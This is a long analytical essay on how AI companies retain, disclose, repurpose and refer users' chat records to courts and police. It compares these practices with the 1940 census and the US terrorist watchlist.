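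Companies don't hand over data for every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests but for only seven of the 20 others. The reports don't give the reasons, so a low rate could reflect refusals, badly drafted requests or a lack of data to disclose.

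OpenAI's 62 content disclosures covered 84 accounts, an average of 1.4 each. Most of the disclosures must have involved one person or a very small group, so the sweeping requests that Pfefferkorn fears were probably rare or absent.

The table leaves out secret national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Neither company discloses how many requests of any kind concerned flagged users or were for scores.

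### How a lawsuit kept deleted chats

In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times argued that ChatGPT reproduced its articles and sought evidence in the chatbot's replies. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted. This was a legal hold, a duty to keep records that might matter in a case.

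If the novelist had deleted the poisoning conversation that June, OpenAI would still have kept it. OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise has an exception for legal reasons, and the court order was such a reason. The chat would have disappeared from the novelist's screen but stayed on OpenAI's servers, even though nobody suspected the novelist of anything and the case was about journalism.

Users had little chance to object. One user, Hunt, told the court that he had learned of the order by chance in an online forum. The judge rejected his description of it as a "nationwide mass surveillance program", according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. That description was excessive, because the order only made a private company keep data for a lawsuit. But Hunt was right that limiting the order to ChatGPT's replies protected users very little, because a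 reply often restates the question.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that autumn, but the chats it had already preserved remained available to the court. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported that these would stay on OpenAI's servers in anonymised form and would probably never be handed directly to the newspapers.

The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI also wanted ordinary chats. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, and she refused to reconsider in early December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but then wanted to give the plaintiffs only the conversations that touched on their work. Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reported that District Judge Sidney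 Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026.

Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists three protections that Stein relied on: the sample was a small part of the billions of logs OpenAI held, the company had removed identifying information, and a court order restricted who could see what remained. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, but that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how thoroughly it removed the personal details. Stein gave users' privacy less weight than that of people whose calls have been wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. Six months later, the Supreme Court refused to apply very similar reasoning to Location History. Stein, however, was deciding what one company had to give another in a lawsuit,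 where the Fourth Amendment wasn't the test.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before the company began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

De-identification suits a copyright case, because the newspapers want to know what ChatGPT wrote, not who read it. It would be useless to someone seeking flagged records, who is usually looking for a particular person.

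Police can stop deletion much more easily. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval. OpenAI's standard 30-day retention limit can thus become six months for someone the police are only looking into. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. A hold applies only to data the provider has stored, including data it was about to delete.

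### When an opponent wants the chats

Private litigants can also try to obtain a particular person's conversations. The simplest way is to demand them from that person, because both sides in a US lawsuit normally have to hand over relevant records. In the custody dispute imagined earlier, the novelist's spouse might get the poisoning chat this way without involving OpenAI.

An opponent in a lawsuit can also request records from the provider. OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for lawyers serving it with civil requests. It promises to produce only what the law allows and to notify users first where legal and appropriate.

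In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give copies of his chat logs to the woman's lawyers within days. If her fears were justified, she urgently needed to know what he was planning. But such an order also means that a suspended user's conversations can quickly reach an opponent, even when the user isn't the one being sued.

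The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations are about to become public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that Judge Corley refused to keep them sealed. Faisal gives the release date as 8 December. Corley found that OpenAI had shown no compelling reason for secrecy, particularly as the press had already published much of the material. Tactical advice and instructions for making weapons or explosives will stay sealed at the plaintiffs' request, along with some identifying details.

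The public has a strong interest in these conversations, and the user is dead. A living person whom OpenAI had wrongly flagged would have a much better argument for secrecy, but would still need someone to make that argument in court, and a company fighting a lawsuit would consider its own reputation first.

### Are chats privileged?

Some communications are legally protected even against a warrant. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations between people and their lawyers, and the work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Many users ask chatbots for legal advice, and flagged users have more reason than most to do so.

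The first major ruling on whether legal privilege protects a user's AI chats went against the user. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal criminal case in New York, had used the consumer version of Claude to organise his thoughts before talking to his lawyers. The FBI arrested him in November 2025 and seized his devices, and his lawyers claimed privilege over 31 documents found on them, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers*. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim on 10 February 2026, reasoning that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not confidential and that no lawyer had told him to use it, as O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) explains.

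McGuireWoods (2026) concludes from the ruling that courts may find a chat wasn't confidential if the provider reserves the right to keep it, train on it or disclose it. Every provider that stores flagged chats for staff to read has reserved a right of this kind, so its safety policy could weaken a user's claim to privilege even in chats that are never flagged. McGuireWoods thinks the result might be different if a lawyer directed the client to use a secure business service with strong confidentiality terms.

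Other courts have been more cautious. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud, but let him claim privilege over particular items later. In a decision made public that month, New York state judge Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for an OpenAI user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, ruling that they were protected legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Her decision and Rakoff's came from different court systems and different kinds of case, so neither overrules the other. For now, if someone asks a chatbot whether a flagged conversation could get them arrested, a prosecutor may be able to read that question too.

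### Requests from other countries

A foreign police force usually has to go through its own government, which asks the US authorities to obtain the data under a treaty, and this can take many months. OpenAI's policy also allows a faster route, in which the company may respond directly to a foreign order if the order would bind a company in that country and if disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. The second condition is important for users in authoritarian countries, but OpenAI decides whether it has been met.

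Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have a contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law before releasing their records. Police elsewhere in Europe generally have to make their requests through Ireland, and European data protection law adds further limits.

Regulators can also ask for records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October 2026 the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

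## How do records come to be used for purposes they were not made for?

The company that holds a record can start repurposing it, or using it for something other than its original purpose, as soon as someone at the company has the idea. Police and litigants have to ask for the record before they can use it.

### How repurposing happens

Suppose a provider flagged the novelist's questions about poison to decide whether to restrict the account. Because the conversation is already sorted and labelled, using it for another purpose takes little extra work, and whoever proposes doing so can usually point to a real benefit. The novelist would bear most of the harm, but may not know that the record exists and has no say in whether it is reused.

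The pressure to use records for new purposes is greatest after a tragedy. If a company had a warning on record and did not act on it, people will ask why, and the easiest response is to promise to use such records more readily. OpenAI announced looser criteria for referrals 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

A company may give a record to someone new, such as by sending the novelist's chat to the police. It may also use the record internally for a new purpose, such as training a classifier. Or it may apply a new standard to old records, as OpenAI would if it rechecked old flags under its looser referral criteria. Outsiders would have trouble noticing that last change, because the company could make it without altering its published policy.

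In the table below, "established" means a company or public body has confirmed the use, "reported" means the evidence comes from outsiders, and "possible" means only that the records would allow it.

| Use | What changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training safety classifiers on flagged chats | Purpose | Established |
| Giving more guarded answers after worrying chats | Purpose | Established as OpenAI's plan |
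| Referring users to the police | User and purpose | Established |
| Rechecking old flags under looser criteria | Standard | Possible |
| Sharing details of child-abuse accounts between platforms | User | Established |
| Sharing lists of users banned over violence or weapons | User | Possible |
| Screening users against watchlists during identity checks | Purpose | Reported as something a vendor's software can do |
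| Adding flagged users to outside watchlists | User and purpose | Possible |

### Training on chats after the user has refused

Anthropic lets people with consumer accounts opt out of having their chats used for training, but the opt-out does not cover flagged chats. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, captured the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. In both, Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its rules or advance AI safety research, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives the narrower example of training models for the team that enforces those rules.

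In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train on ordinary chats without permission, but it already made an exception for flagged ones. It separated these from the user's ID before training on them and kept the right to reconnect them if it needed to act against the user. Wheeler (2025) pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic kept this exception when, in 2025, it began training on ordinary chats unless users opted out.

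This is probably the least harmful use in the table. A classifier needs examples of real evasion, and if anyone could opt out, the people trying hardest to evade it would. But a novelist who had opted out of training to protect an unpublished manuscript would lose that protection if mistakenly flagged. If no reviewer corrected the mistake, the manuscript could also train the classifier to treat murder mysteries as dangerous, and it would flag other novelists. Removing the text afterwards is hard, and Anthropic warns in its policy that users' rights over training data are limited and that acting on requests to exercise them is complex.

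OpenAI plans to let earlier chats affect later answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in a post on 30 October 2026 that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that someone could misuse. That could deny help to a person building up to an attack, but the novelist could also get a vague answer to a genuine question about a medicine, without knowing that the murder plot was the reason.

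### Referrals and the emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from voluntarily giving the government the content of people's messages, but section 2702 of title 18 makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose content, without a judge's approval, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require providers to disclose anything, and it still applies if a provider's good-faith belief turns out to be wrong.

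Congress has already loosened this test once. The original 2001 exception required a provider to reasonably believe there was an immediate danger. A year later, Congress removed the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, notes that the good-faith test does not depend on how sensitive the material is, and that a chat with Claude may read more like a therapy session than a text message.

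Judge Corley's ruling in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits also makes it uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. If higher courts decided that it doesn't, providers would not need its emergency exception, and their own promises to users would be one of the few limits on what they could voluntarily disclose.

OpenAI says its reviewers may contact the police when they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the company does not report users to the police if they threaten only themselves.

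Anthropic's position is less clear because its policies set different thresholds for disclosure. Its policy on government requests requires legal process except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Its privacy policy is much broader, allowing disclosure that Anthropic believes is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, or to address illegal activity. A smashed shop window could arguably justify disclosure under the privacy policy but not under the emergency exception. Neither policy sets a threshold for when Anthropic would call the police on its own initiative.

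OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the figure, and it gave no breakdown either. Still, the number is large compared with the 146 government requests for content that OpenAI received in the first half of the year. Unless the rate of those requests has roughly tripled since, OpenAI now makes referrals more often than it receives such requests. The company plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027.

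Anthropic has not published a count of its referrals. It listed zero emergency requests for the second half of 2025, but that figure covers only requests from governments, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). A reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence that Anthropic had told the police nothing.

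### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that she had got a new gun and that this was the last chance. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) cites the arrest report for these times and messages.

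According to that report, Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because they were so severe, and the reviewers told the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed this sequence. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. The sheriff later said the woman had told deputies she used AI like a "diary".

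On 30 September, prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). No outcome was public by early December.

If the arrest report is accurate, Anthropic had good reason to call the police. The messages named a target and mentioned a new gun, and they came less than a day apart. Unlike the reviewers, the police could visit the woman or ask her family whether she meant it.

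The prosecution is harder to justify. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quotes Florida's statute, which applies to someone who sends or transmits a threat in a way that "may be viewed by another person". A threat in a paper diary kept in a drawer would presumably not qualify. A prosecutor could argue that a threat typed to Claude does, because Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats, in which case the safety review would supply part of the crime. Her lawyer could answer that she never meant to communicate with any person, and that the law exists to punish people who frighten others.

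McArthur found that local authorities had already used this law to arrest at least two dozen children in the same county between January 2020 and December 2022.

The emergency exception allowed Anthropic to hand over the messages, but it does not restrict what the police do with them afterwards. Anthropic made the record to enforce its own rules. The record first served as a warning and then, within days and after officers had detained her, as evidence for a felony charge.

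### Do referrals save lives?

A case from elsewhere in Florida better supports referrals. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. He soon began threatening rape and murder, and wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. In one version of the plan, he would wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. 虎嗅网 reports that he also told ChatGPT she knew nothing of these threats.

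OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. By then he was also threatening her family. Officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her from a series of app-generated phone numbers. She had saved screenshots, and the police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. The plea agreement spared him prison and a felony conviction on his record.

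People who favour referrals can reasonably say that they exist for cases like this. The woman had been afraid enough to end the relationship by telephone, but she couldn't take precautions against a plan she had never heard of. The police also had evidence beyond the chats, because her screenshots showed he was already acting on his obsession.

Nobody can know whether he would have killed her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but 박 reports that his lawyer said he owned no guns. The arrest came about two months after the first threats, so the referral would have been too late if he had kept to his own deadline.

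Critics answer that the practice could lead to deaths elsewhere. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot, and so miss a suggestion to get help. 虎嗅网 compares this to the problem therapists have faced since *Tarasoff*, the 1976 California Supreme Court ruling that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask further questions and can lose their licence, whereas OpenAI's reviewers work from a transcript and no outside body checks their decisions. The harm critics describe is plausible but has not been measured, and there is still little evidence that chatbot users censor themselves on a large scale.

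The public also sees a biased sample of referrals. An arrest produces court records and headlines, but a police visit to someone who was only angry, or writing a thriller, usually produces neither. In *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Downing (2026) counted the Florida case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, but OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in roughly the same period. Some of the rest may have led to quiet help or to investigations that are still open, and some must have been mistakes. A vindictive partner with access to someone's account could even deliberately cause a mistaken referral by typing threats into it.

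Companies may also have interests of their own. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier referral by Anthropic, in San Francisco, of a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. A company is entitled to report threats against its staff, but it is a poor judge of how serious they are. Brinsa found no published threshold for that referral or for the one in Florida.

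The evidence favours allowing referrals when a user threatens an identifiable person or place and the police can check the threat against other facts. There is too little evidence to support much wider referrals until companies publish what happened to the people they reported.

### Sharing between companies

AI companies could share their ban lists, and online platforms already do something similar to fight child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. It lets companies exchange signals, such as usernames and email addresses, linked to accounts that broke their child-safety rules. A company that receives a signal is supposed to investigate for itself before acting. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, links to Lantern when it argues that many organisations have to coordinate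 against online predators, but the link alone does not establish that OpenAI exchanges signals through it.

There is no public evidence that AI companies share lists of people flagged for violence or weapons. However, Anthropic's July 2026 policy, as captured by ConductAtlas, allows it to share personal data with business partners and receive it from them to investigate violations of its usage rules. The January version didn't mention that purpose. The new wording could simply cover a contractor who investigates fraud, but it is broad enough to let companies exchange lists of banned accounts.

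Lantern works as well as it does partly because companies broadly agree about what child abuse material is, but they don't agree about which questions are dangerous. If Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged a biology student and another company accepted the label, the student could lose access to both companies' models. The second company would have trouble correcting the mistake without the conversation, and sending it would expose the student further.

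### Identity checks and outside watchlists

A provider can keep out a banned user more reliably if it knows who the user is. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has described age and identity checks that may collect a government identity document, a photograph or video, and a template of the user's facial geometry. A company called Persona runs the checks and stores the data on Anthropic's instructions, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on this data, and that the data would be shared beyond the user, Persona and Anthropic only in response to valid legal process.

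Persona also serves customers who want more than document verification. In February 2026, security researchers reported finding exposed Persona code that could compare faces with watchlists and search for news linking a person to subjects such as terrorism. Banks need such tools, and American companies in general are barred from doing business with people under sanctions. The code shows what Persona can sell, but not whether an AI provider has used those features on people its classifiers flagged.

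The danger would come from combining the two kinds of record. A provider that learned of a watchlist match might read an ambiguous chat as a threat. If it then reported the user, whoever ran the watchlist might take the report as confirmation of the original entry. Each organisation would be relying on the other's suspicion without having learned anything new about the person.

### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

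The best-documented American example of repurposing involves the 1940 census. President Roosevelt's proclamation assured people that answering could not harm anyone, and the law barred the Census Bureau from letting anyone use the answers against the people who gave them. The form asked for each person's place of birth and race, with Japanese as one of the race categories.

Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Census Bureau was producing tables of where Japanese Americans lived. In January 1942 its director, J. C. Capt, told an advisory committee that if the authorities found people missing from an area, he would give them the means to check on individuals, despite the confidentiality law. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer reconstructed these events from government archives, mainly in *After Pearl Harbor* (2000) and *Census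 Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007).

On 19 February 1942, Roosevelt signed the order that led to the mass removal of people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The Census Bureau sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help the Army there, and supplied counts for areas as small as a city block. These tables contained no names, so the Bureau could regard them as ordinary statistics. The Army used them to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people, about two-thirds of them American citizens.

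The Second War Powers Act, which became law on 27 March, allowed the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw the Bureau, to give census information to any government department for use in the war, despite confidentiality rules in other laws. It applied to answers that people had given two years earlier under the old promise of confidentiality.

In August 1943 the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, asked the Census Bureau for details of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau supplied 79 names within seven days. Anderson and Seltzer, who found the correspondence, thought the quick reply suggested an established procedure. They did not find proof that the Bureau had supplied names for the removals on the West Coast. The wartime provision allowing such disclosures ended in 1947, and in 2000 the Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its part in the internment.

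The census records went through all three changes. The Army and the Secret Service were new users with new purposes, and Congress applied a new standard to answers that people could no longer take back. The Bureau had already sorted the records, much as a classifier does when it labels a conversation. The block tables harmed people without naming anyone, so anonymity may not be enough protection. A count of "extremism" flags by neighbourhood could likewise direct police to a community.

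The comparison fails in other respects. Everyone had to answer the census, and its race question recorded ancestry, which has nothing to do with danger. People are flagged for something they typed, and a few of them are planning violence. The government already held the census answers, but it normally needs a warrant for chats that a company doesn't volunteer. The census also probably made less difference than it first seems, because the Army could have found most Japanese American neighbourhoods without it, though more slowly.

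Private records are easier to repurpose in one respect, because a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic published new disclosure terms on 8 June 2026, and they took effect a month later. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as "added clarity" about when the company may share data. This is partly fair, since the old terms already permitted any disclosure the law allowed. US regulators can object when a company applies a weaker privacy promise to data it has already collected, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons. But regulators would first have to notice the change, and a company that only lowers its internal threshold for referrals doesn't have to publish anything.

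## What does the history of terrorist watchlists show?

The US government's terrorist watchlist is a better guide than the 1940 census to how officials maintain a list of suspects, because the census covered everyone. Like an AI provider's reviewers, the officials who compile the watchlist judge people by what they might do, usually without telling them. Government auditors have examined its records several times since 2005, and a few of the people on it have managed to contest their entries in court.

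### How a name gets on the list

An embassy, intelligence agency or law enforcement agency first nominates someone for the watchlist. Analysts at the FBI check nominations of domestic suspects, and analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center check those of international suspects. Analysts at the Terrorist Screening Center then check each nomination again. The FBI runs this center, which the government set up in 2003 to merge at least a dozen separate lists.

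To nominate someone to the watchlist, an agency must reasonably suspect that the person is involved in terrorism or is preparing or helping it. The suspicion must rest on specific facts and sensible inferences from them, a lower standard than police must meet for a search warrant. A hunch isn't enough, and neither is a person's religion or political speech alone. But the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a majority staff report from December 2023, describes "exception records" that don't have to meet even this standard. They can cover relatives and associates of suspects, and officials use them mainly to decide who may enter the country.

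People can be put on the watchlist before anyone has established much about them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008) explains that the FBI generally nominated everyone it was investigating for terrorism, including people in preliminary investigations, which were meant to find out whether they had any link to terrorism at all. According to figures that the government disclosed in a lawsuit, agencies made about 469,000 nominations in 2013, and the Terrorist Screening Center rejected about 1% of them. That rate doesn't suggest a demanding final review, although earlier checks may have removed the weak cases.

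The no-fly list is a small part of the watchlist and has stricter criteria. To add someone, officials must judge that the person threatens an aircraft or could carry out some other violent attack. In 2016 the list held about 81,000 people, fewer than 1,000 of them Americans, according to figures that Senator Dianne Feinstein's office released. People on the Selectee list, another part of the watchlist, can fly after extra searches.

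Border officers, visa officials and local police check people against extracts from the watchlist, and foreign governments receive some of the information. The Senate committee's staff found that more than 500 private organisations also had access to part of it, including college and hospital police forces. An airline's copy of the no-fly list leaked in 2023.

| Date | Size of the watchlist | Americans |
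|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | About 150,000 records | Not stated |
| April 2007 | 724,442 records | Not stated |
| November 2022 | About 1.8 million records | Fewer than 7,000 records |
| January 2025 | More than 1 million people | About 6,000 people |

The last row gives the latest count by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, as reported in Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. This count doesn't mean the list shrank, because one person can have several records.

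Part of the watchlist's growth followed Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. The government had enough information to put him on the watchlist but hadn't done so. After the attack, it rewrote its nomination procedures, and agencies nominated more people. OpenAI similarly loosened its criteria for referrals after Tumbler Ridge.

### What the auditors found

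The most detailed figures come from a September 2007 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Auditors tested 105 records that had already passed the Terrorist Screening Center's routine review and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. Most of these were identifying details that didn't match between databases. An entry for a real terrorist can have the wrong date of birth, so the 38% figure doesn't show what share of the people listed were innocent.

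Such mistakes can hurt innocent people who resemble someone on the list, or let a suspect through. The auditors found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that had never reached all the officials who needed them at borders, in visa offices or on patrol. One person had two records, only one of which included a warning that the person was armed and dangerous.

A separate review of the no-fly list went much better. Staff at the centre spent about six months comparing every entry with new guidance on who belonged there. They concluded that only 34,230 of the 71,872 records, fewer than half, should stay. They recommended moving 22,412 of the others to the Selectee list and found that another 5,086 people belonged on neither list. When the auditors tested 15 records from this review, they found virtually no errors. The centre could therefore check its entries properly, but it took a special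 project to do it.

The centre had also found 2,682 records that weren't reaching any screening system. It decided that 2,118 of them shouldn't have been on the watchlist. Those records probably hadn't stopped anyone from travelling, but they had stayed in the database because nobody regularly looked for such records.

Complaints revealed more errors. By February 2007 the centre had closed 388 requests for redress, the procedure by which a listed person can contest an entry, and had changed or deleted 45% of the watchlist records involved. As with Anthropic's overturned bans, this isn't an error rate for the whole list, because people who complain are more likely than others to have been wronged and some of the changes were routine updates.

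The 2008 audit helps to explain why old entries stayed on the watchlist. When FBI agents closed an investigation, they had to file separate paperwork to remove the person, and officials at headquarters believed that agents often didn't file it. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center were also creating watchlist records from intelligence reports that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration had shared, and naming those agencies as the source. Neither agency knew about these records, so neither was updating or removing them.

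In 2009 the Inspector General found that the FBI had failed to update entries in 67% of the cases that needed it and had failed to remove 8% of the people it should have removed, Courthouse News (2009) reported. One person stayed on the list five years too long. The figures came from a review of 216 terrorism cases, according to The Washington Times (2009), which quoted Senator Patrick Leahy's complaint that the FBI had been late in removing people in 72% of cases. The FBI also had not nominated for the list 15% of the people it was investigating for terrorism. Auditors later found no such cases, Courthouse News reported.

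There are no comparable figures for how well the FBI removes people from the list today. The Senate committee's staff found that the Department of Homeland Security, which receives travellers' complaints, doesn't tell Congress how many errors it corrects in response. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had written that a 2003 presidential directive requires agencies to take people off the list once no link to terrorism remains, but the FBI told the staff that the directive contains no such requirement.

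The oversight board also recommended changes in January 2025, but it is now badly placed to follow them up. All but one of its members were removed that year, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The old problems also persist. HSToday, summarising a recent GAO review, reports that some Americans have faced delays or missed flights because officials confused them with someone on the list or kept them on the list too long.

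### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

Rahinah Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University when an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form about her in November 2004. The instructions were to tick the screening lists she should stay off, but the agent did the opposite and accidentally put her on the no-fly list. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her in front of her teenage daughter and held her for about two hours. She flew home the next day. The State Department then revoked her visa, and she had to finish her doctorate from abroad.

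She sued in 2006. The government tried for years to have the case dismissed and claimed that even her status on the lists was secret. The agent discovered his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup compared an entry of this kind to "a bad credit report that will never go away" and ordered the government to trace the error through its databases and correct it.

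In 2009, the government put Ibrahim back on the wider watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. But by the time of the trial, it had conceded that she was no threat to national security.

The analysts who handled the nomination had no obvious way to catch the mistake, because a correctly completed form would have looked much the same. Only the agent could have spotted it, and nobody asked him about the form for almost nine years.

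### Latif and the right to an answer

Ayman Latif, a disabled Marine veteran, was living in Egypt in 2010 when he found he could no longer fly home to the United States. He and 12 other Americans sued. They had all applied for redress and received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the no-fly list.

Judge Anna Brown ruled in June 2014 that this process was unconstitutional. Officials could list someone on reasonable suspicion, based on a record that contained only their own side. People who didn't know the accusation couldn't correct it, so the risk of mistakes was high. That October, after four years of litigation, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

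The government now tells Americans who have been refused boarding whether they are on the no-fly list, if they ask. It sometimes summarizes its reasons and lets them reply in writing. It doesn't hold a hearing, and it can withhold the reasons entirely if it considers them too sensitive. A federal appeals court approved the new procedure in 2019. People who are only on the wider watchlist still don't get an answer.

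During that second stage of the case, the plaintiffs raised an objection that applies to any list of predicted offenders. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued on their behalf that the government had no tested method for predicting who would commit terrorism, and no known error rate. The appeals court didn't require one. Terrorism is so rare that predictions of it are difficult to test properly, so nobody can say how many people on the no-fly list would ever have carried out an attack.

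### Fikre and the unexplained removal

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, was on a business trip to Sudan when two FBI agents told him he was on the no-fly list. By his account, they offered to take him off it if he would inform on members of his mosque, and he refused. He also alleges that the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. He eventually reached Sweden and didn't return to the United States until 2015.

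The government took Yonas Fikre off the No Fly List in 2016, while his lawsuit was in progress, and argued that he no longer had anything to sue about. It promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Fikre still didn't know why he had been listed, and the promise left the government free to relist him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court decided only whether the case could continue, so it did not test his allegations.

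If the allegations are true, agents also used the list to recruit informants, which gave them a reason to leave people on it so that they could offer removal in exchange for cooperation.

### The case for the list

Defenders of watchlists can point to attacks that fuller lists might have prevented. On 11 September 2001, the aviation authorities' no-fly list had 12 names on it. The CIA had known about two of the future hijackers since early 2000 but didn't ask for them to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001, when both were already in the United States. Abdulmutallab's father had warned American officials about him weeks before the Detroit flight, and the nearly 300 people on board survived because the bomb didn't work properly.

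A single bombing can kill so many people that even a very imprecise list might be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a list names 50,000 people and stops the one person among them who would have destroyed an aircraft with 300 people on board. The list would save one life for every 167 people on it. Most people would accept a few extra searches for 167 travellers to save one life, but stranding some of those travellers abroad for years, as happened to Fikre, is much harder to accept. The argument therefore supports the Selectee list better than the no-fly list, and it assumes that the bomber wouldn't find another target or send someone else.

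There are also serious reasons for secrecy. If the government told everyone who asked whether they were on the list, a terrorist group could have its members ask and then choose one who wasn't listed. The reasons for an entry may also reveal an informant or a phone tap. These are good reasons to hide some of the evidence, but weaker reasons to refuse to confirm a listing to someone whom airlines have repeatedly turned away, because that person already knows.

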